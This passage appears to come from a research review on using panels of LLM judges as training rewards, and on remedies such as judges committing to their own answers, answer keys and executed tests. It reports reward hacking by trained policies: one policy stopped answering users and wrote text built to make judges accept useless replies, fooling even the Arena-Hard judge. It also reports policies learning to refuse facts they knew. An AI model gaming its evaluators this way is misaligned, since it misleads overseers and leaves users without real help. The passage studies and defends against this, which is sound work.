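These studies mostly used fixed answers or selected among samples. Training is a harder test for a panel, because the policy can learn to write whatever all the members accept.

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment on grade-school problems with a stricter reward, given only when judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted an answer. The three judges unanimously accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 73% after, with no change in accuracy. The panel's acceptance rate for correct answers had been 36 points higher than for wrong ones, and training cut that gap to 6 points. Qwen3-14B, a larger judge not used in the reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after.

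The panel did better than Qwen3-4B alone, which went from 65% to 89% on the same problems. But requiring three companies' models to agree only slowed the problem. When Zhou gave the same three judges the answers from ordinary self-play, they unanimously accepted 581 wrong ones. Independent judges with the same error rates would have unanimously accepted about 497. All three judges newly accepted 255 answers after training, and all three had rejected 117 of these before it.

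According to Zhou, no other way of counting the votes would have fixed this. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and an extra vote in favour never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection, then making wrong answers look more plausible can never lower the panel's false-positive rate. This holds for majority, weighted and unanimous voting. A panel can avoid the problem only if some member rejects plausible wrong answers for a reason other than how they look.

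The judges on a panel can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance trained two policies against a majority vote of five open judges. The vote classified answers as right or wrong better than any of its members did. Yet it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, much as the strict single judges had. After training, the two policies refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before.

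The judges came from different developers, but when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. This was partly because the vote was strict: Yue and Vance had set it to accept only 35% of the answers. A looser setting would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for one policy and four for the other. A lenient panel might therefore do less damage, but they did not train with that setting.

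### Judges that reason before scoring

Asking Kohli's nine judges for step-by-step reasoning made their errors more alike, although working through an answer before scoring it could make a judge rely less on appearances. The average correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456, the effective number of judges fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning judges as a training reward for general requests, which have no answer key. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, and others first wrote out reasoning, as the reference judge did. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps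 and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Policies trained against the immediate judges soon scored close to the maximum with those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and neither a penalty for drift nor a checklist written by the reference judge prevented it. On a fixed set of answers, the small judge with the checklist agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), so the agreement scores did not show which judge would remain reliable in training.

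With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising to the end. This worked only when the small judge had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning and the reasoning was long, averaging nearly 1,000 tokens. Judges that reasoned for about 40 or 200 tokens produced weaker policies.

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 outputs from the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. It had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text meant to make the judge see a useless reply as a good one. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against this did not help. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, which preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. That placed the eight-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. The two other policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so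 the outcome depended partly on the starting model.

The small judges had learned to reason like the reference judge, so they probably learned its weaknesses too, and a policy that exploited one judge could also fool the other. If so, longer reasoning made the judges agree more without making either a better measure of quality. The problem did not show up in the scores, and Liu and colleagues found it only by reading the outputs.

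### A judge that commits to its own answer

Zhou's most effective remedy required the judge to write its own final answer first and to accept the candidate only if the two answers matched. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B accepted wrong answers from the policy after self-play.

| What the judge did | Wrong answers accepted | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the answer it was shown | 91% | 1,319 |
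| Followed an instruction to recompute the solution and reject if unsure | 71.9% | 128 |
| Wrote its own answer first, with the candidate in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem without seeing the candidate | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The instruction to recompute had little effect because the candidate's answer could still influence the judge's working, as it did with GPT-4 in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Having the judge commit to its own answer first removes most of that influence. The judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so an independent judge of its ability would make mistakes on about 7% of them and accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The 71.9% is about ten times that limit, so the judge was not working independently.

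Style also can't directly affect the verdict under this rule, because the verdict depends on whether two final answers match. The rule also worked with a second judge, Llama-3.1-8B. When that model had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 3.5% of wrong answers, and its acceptance rate was 91 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. When it scored the answers as shown, the gap was 8 points.

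One judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. When it provided the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the inflated pass rate, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same.

The method needs an answer that software can compare, such as a number. Two good essays will not match, and two correct programs can differ on every line. For code, Zhou had the judge write its own solution and then compare the approaches, which was less reliable. Committing to a solution first cut Qwen3-8B's judge–truth gap in the best-of-16 coding test from 38 points to 23.

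The judge must also be able to solve the task. With Qwen3-1.7B, a weaker judge whose own programs were mostly wrong, committing to its own answer first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points. A weak judge will also reject correct answers that differ from its own mistakes. Solving takes longer than scoring. In one of Zhou's experiments, the solving judge had 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge had 256.

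The hardest requirement to check is that the judge's errors are independent of the generator's. Zhou's arithmetic experiment made this easy, because the generator could not use extended reasoning and made most of its mistakes on problems that the judge could solve. When a generator uses its full ability, a similar judge is more likely to get the same problems wrong. Suppose the judge is wrong on 30% of the problems that the generator gets wrong, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases. It will then accept 18% of the generator's wrong answers, even if it commits to its own answer before seeing the generator's. This kind of shared error occurred in Gozel's range-merging task, where the judge tended to make the generator's mistake when it wrote the program itself.

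Yue and Vance tried an extreme version, in which the policy supplied its own answer key. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On a 100-point scale, policies trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of policies trained with the real answer key. They also refused to name only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known.

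That experiment taught the policy when to answer, which mainly requires its answers to be less consistent when they are wrong. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 samples agreed. Training on its own vote therefore rewarded many errors, and the result was 3.4 points below training with the answer key. Raising the agreement threshold to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires some questions with known answers.

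### Answer keys and executed tests

An answer key does not share the generator's mistakes, and a candidate's wording cannot change it, but it can reject correct answers that it does not list. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the key's short answers missed 37–39% of correct answers, compared with 4–13% on two other sets. Llama trained on rewards from this key declined to answer 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before training. Four of six Qwen runs answered "I don't know" to every question.

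A judge that sees the reference answer can recognise a correct answer in different words. Yue and Vance found that with such a judge, at its normal threshold, the policies lost none of the former-state capitals, and Llama scored 65.1 on NQ-open, compared with 59.8 with the answer key. But the judge still reads the candidate answer, so the answer's style can affect the verdict, as hedges did in EMBER. When Yue and Vance made the same judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of answers, its policies began to refuse former-state capitals as well.

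Executed tests are the nearest equivalent for code. A program that fails a test cannot make up for it with tidy comments and structure, even if a judge likes them. Tests also accept correct programs that look nothing like the developer's solution, which neither an exact match nor a committed answer can do reliably. However, they miss any error they do not check for, as happened with the range-merging program in Gozel's experiment.

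Answer keys and tests take effort to write, and a committed answer takes computing time, but all three work only on tasks where an answer can be right or wrong. For advice, essays and most conversation, developers have human readers and other judges to compare with. The two outside references that Afrin and Shihab tried on open-ended prompts tended, if anything, to rank the answers in opposite orders.
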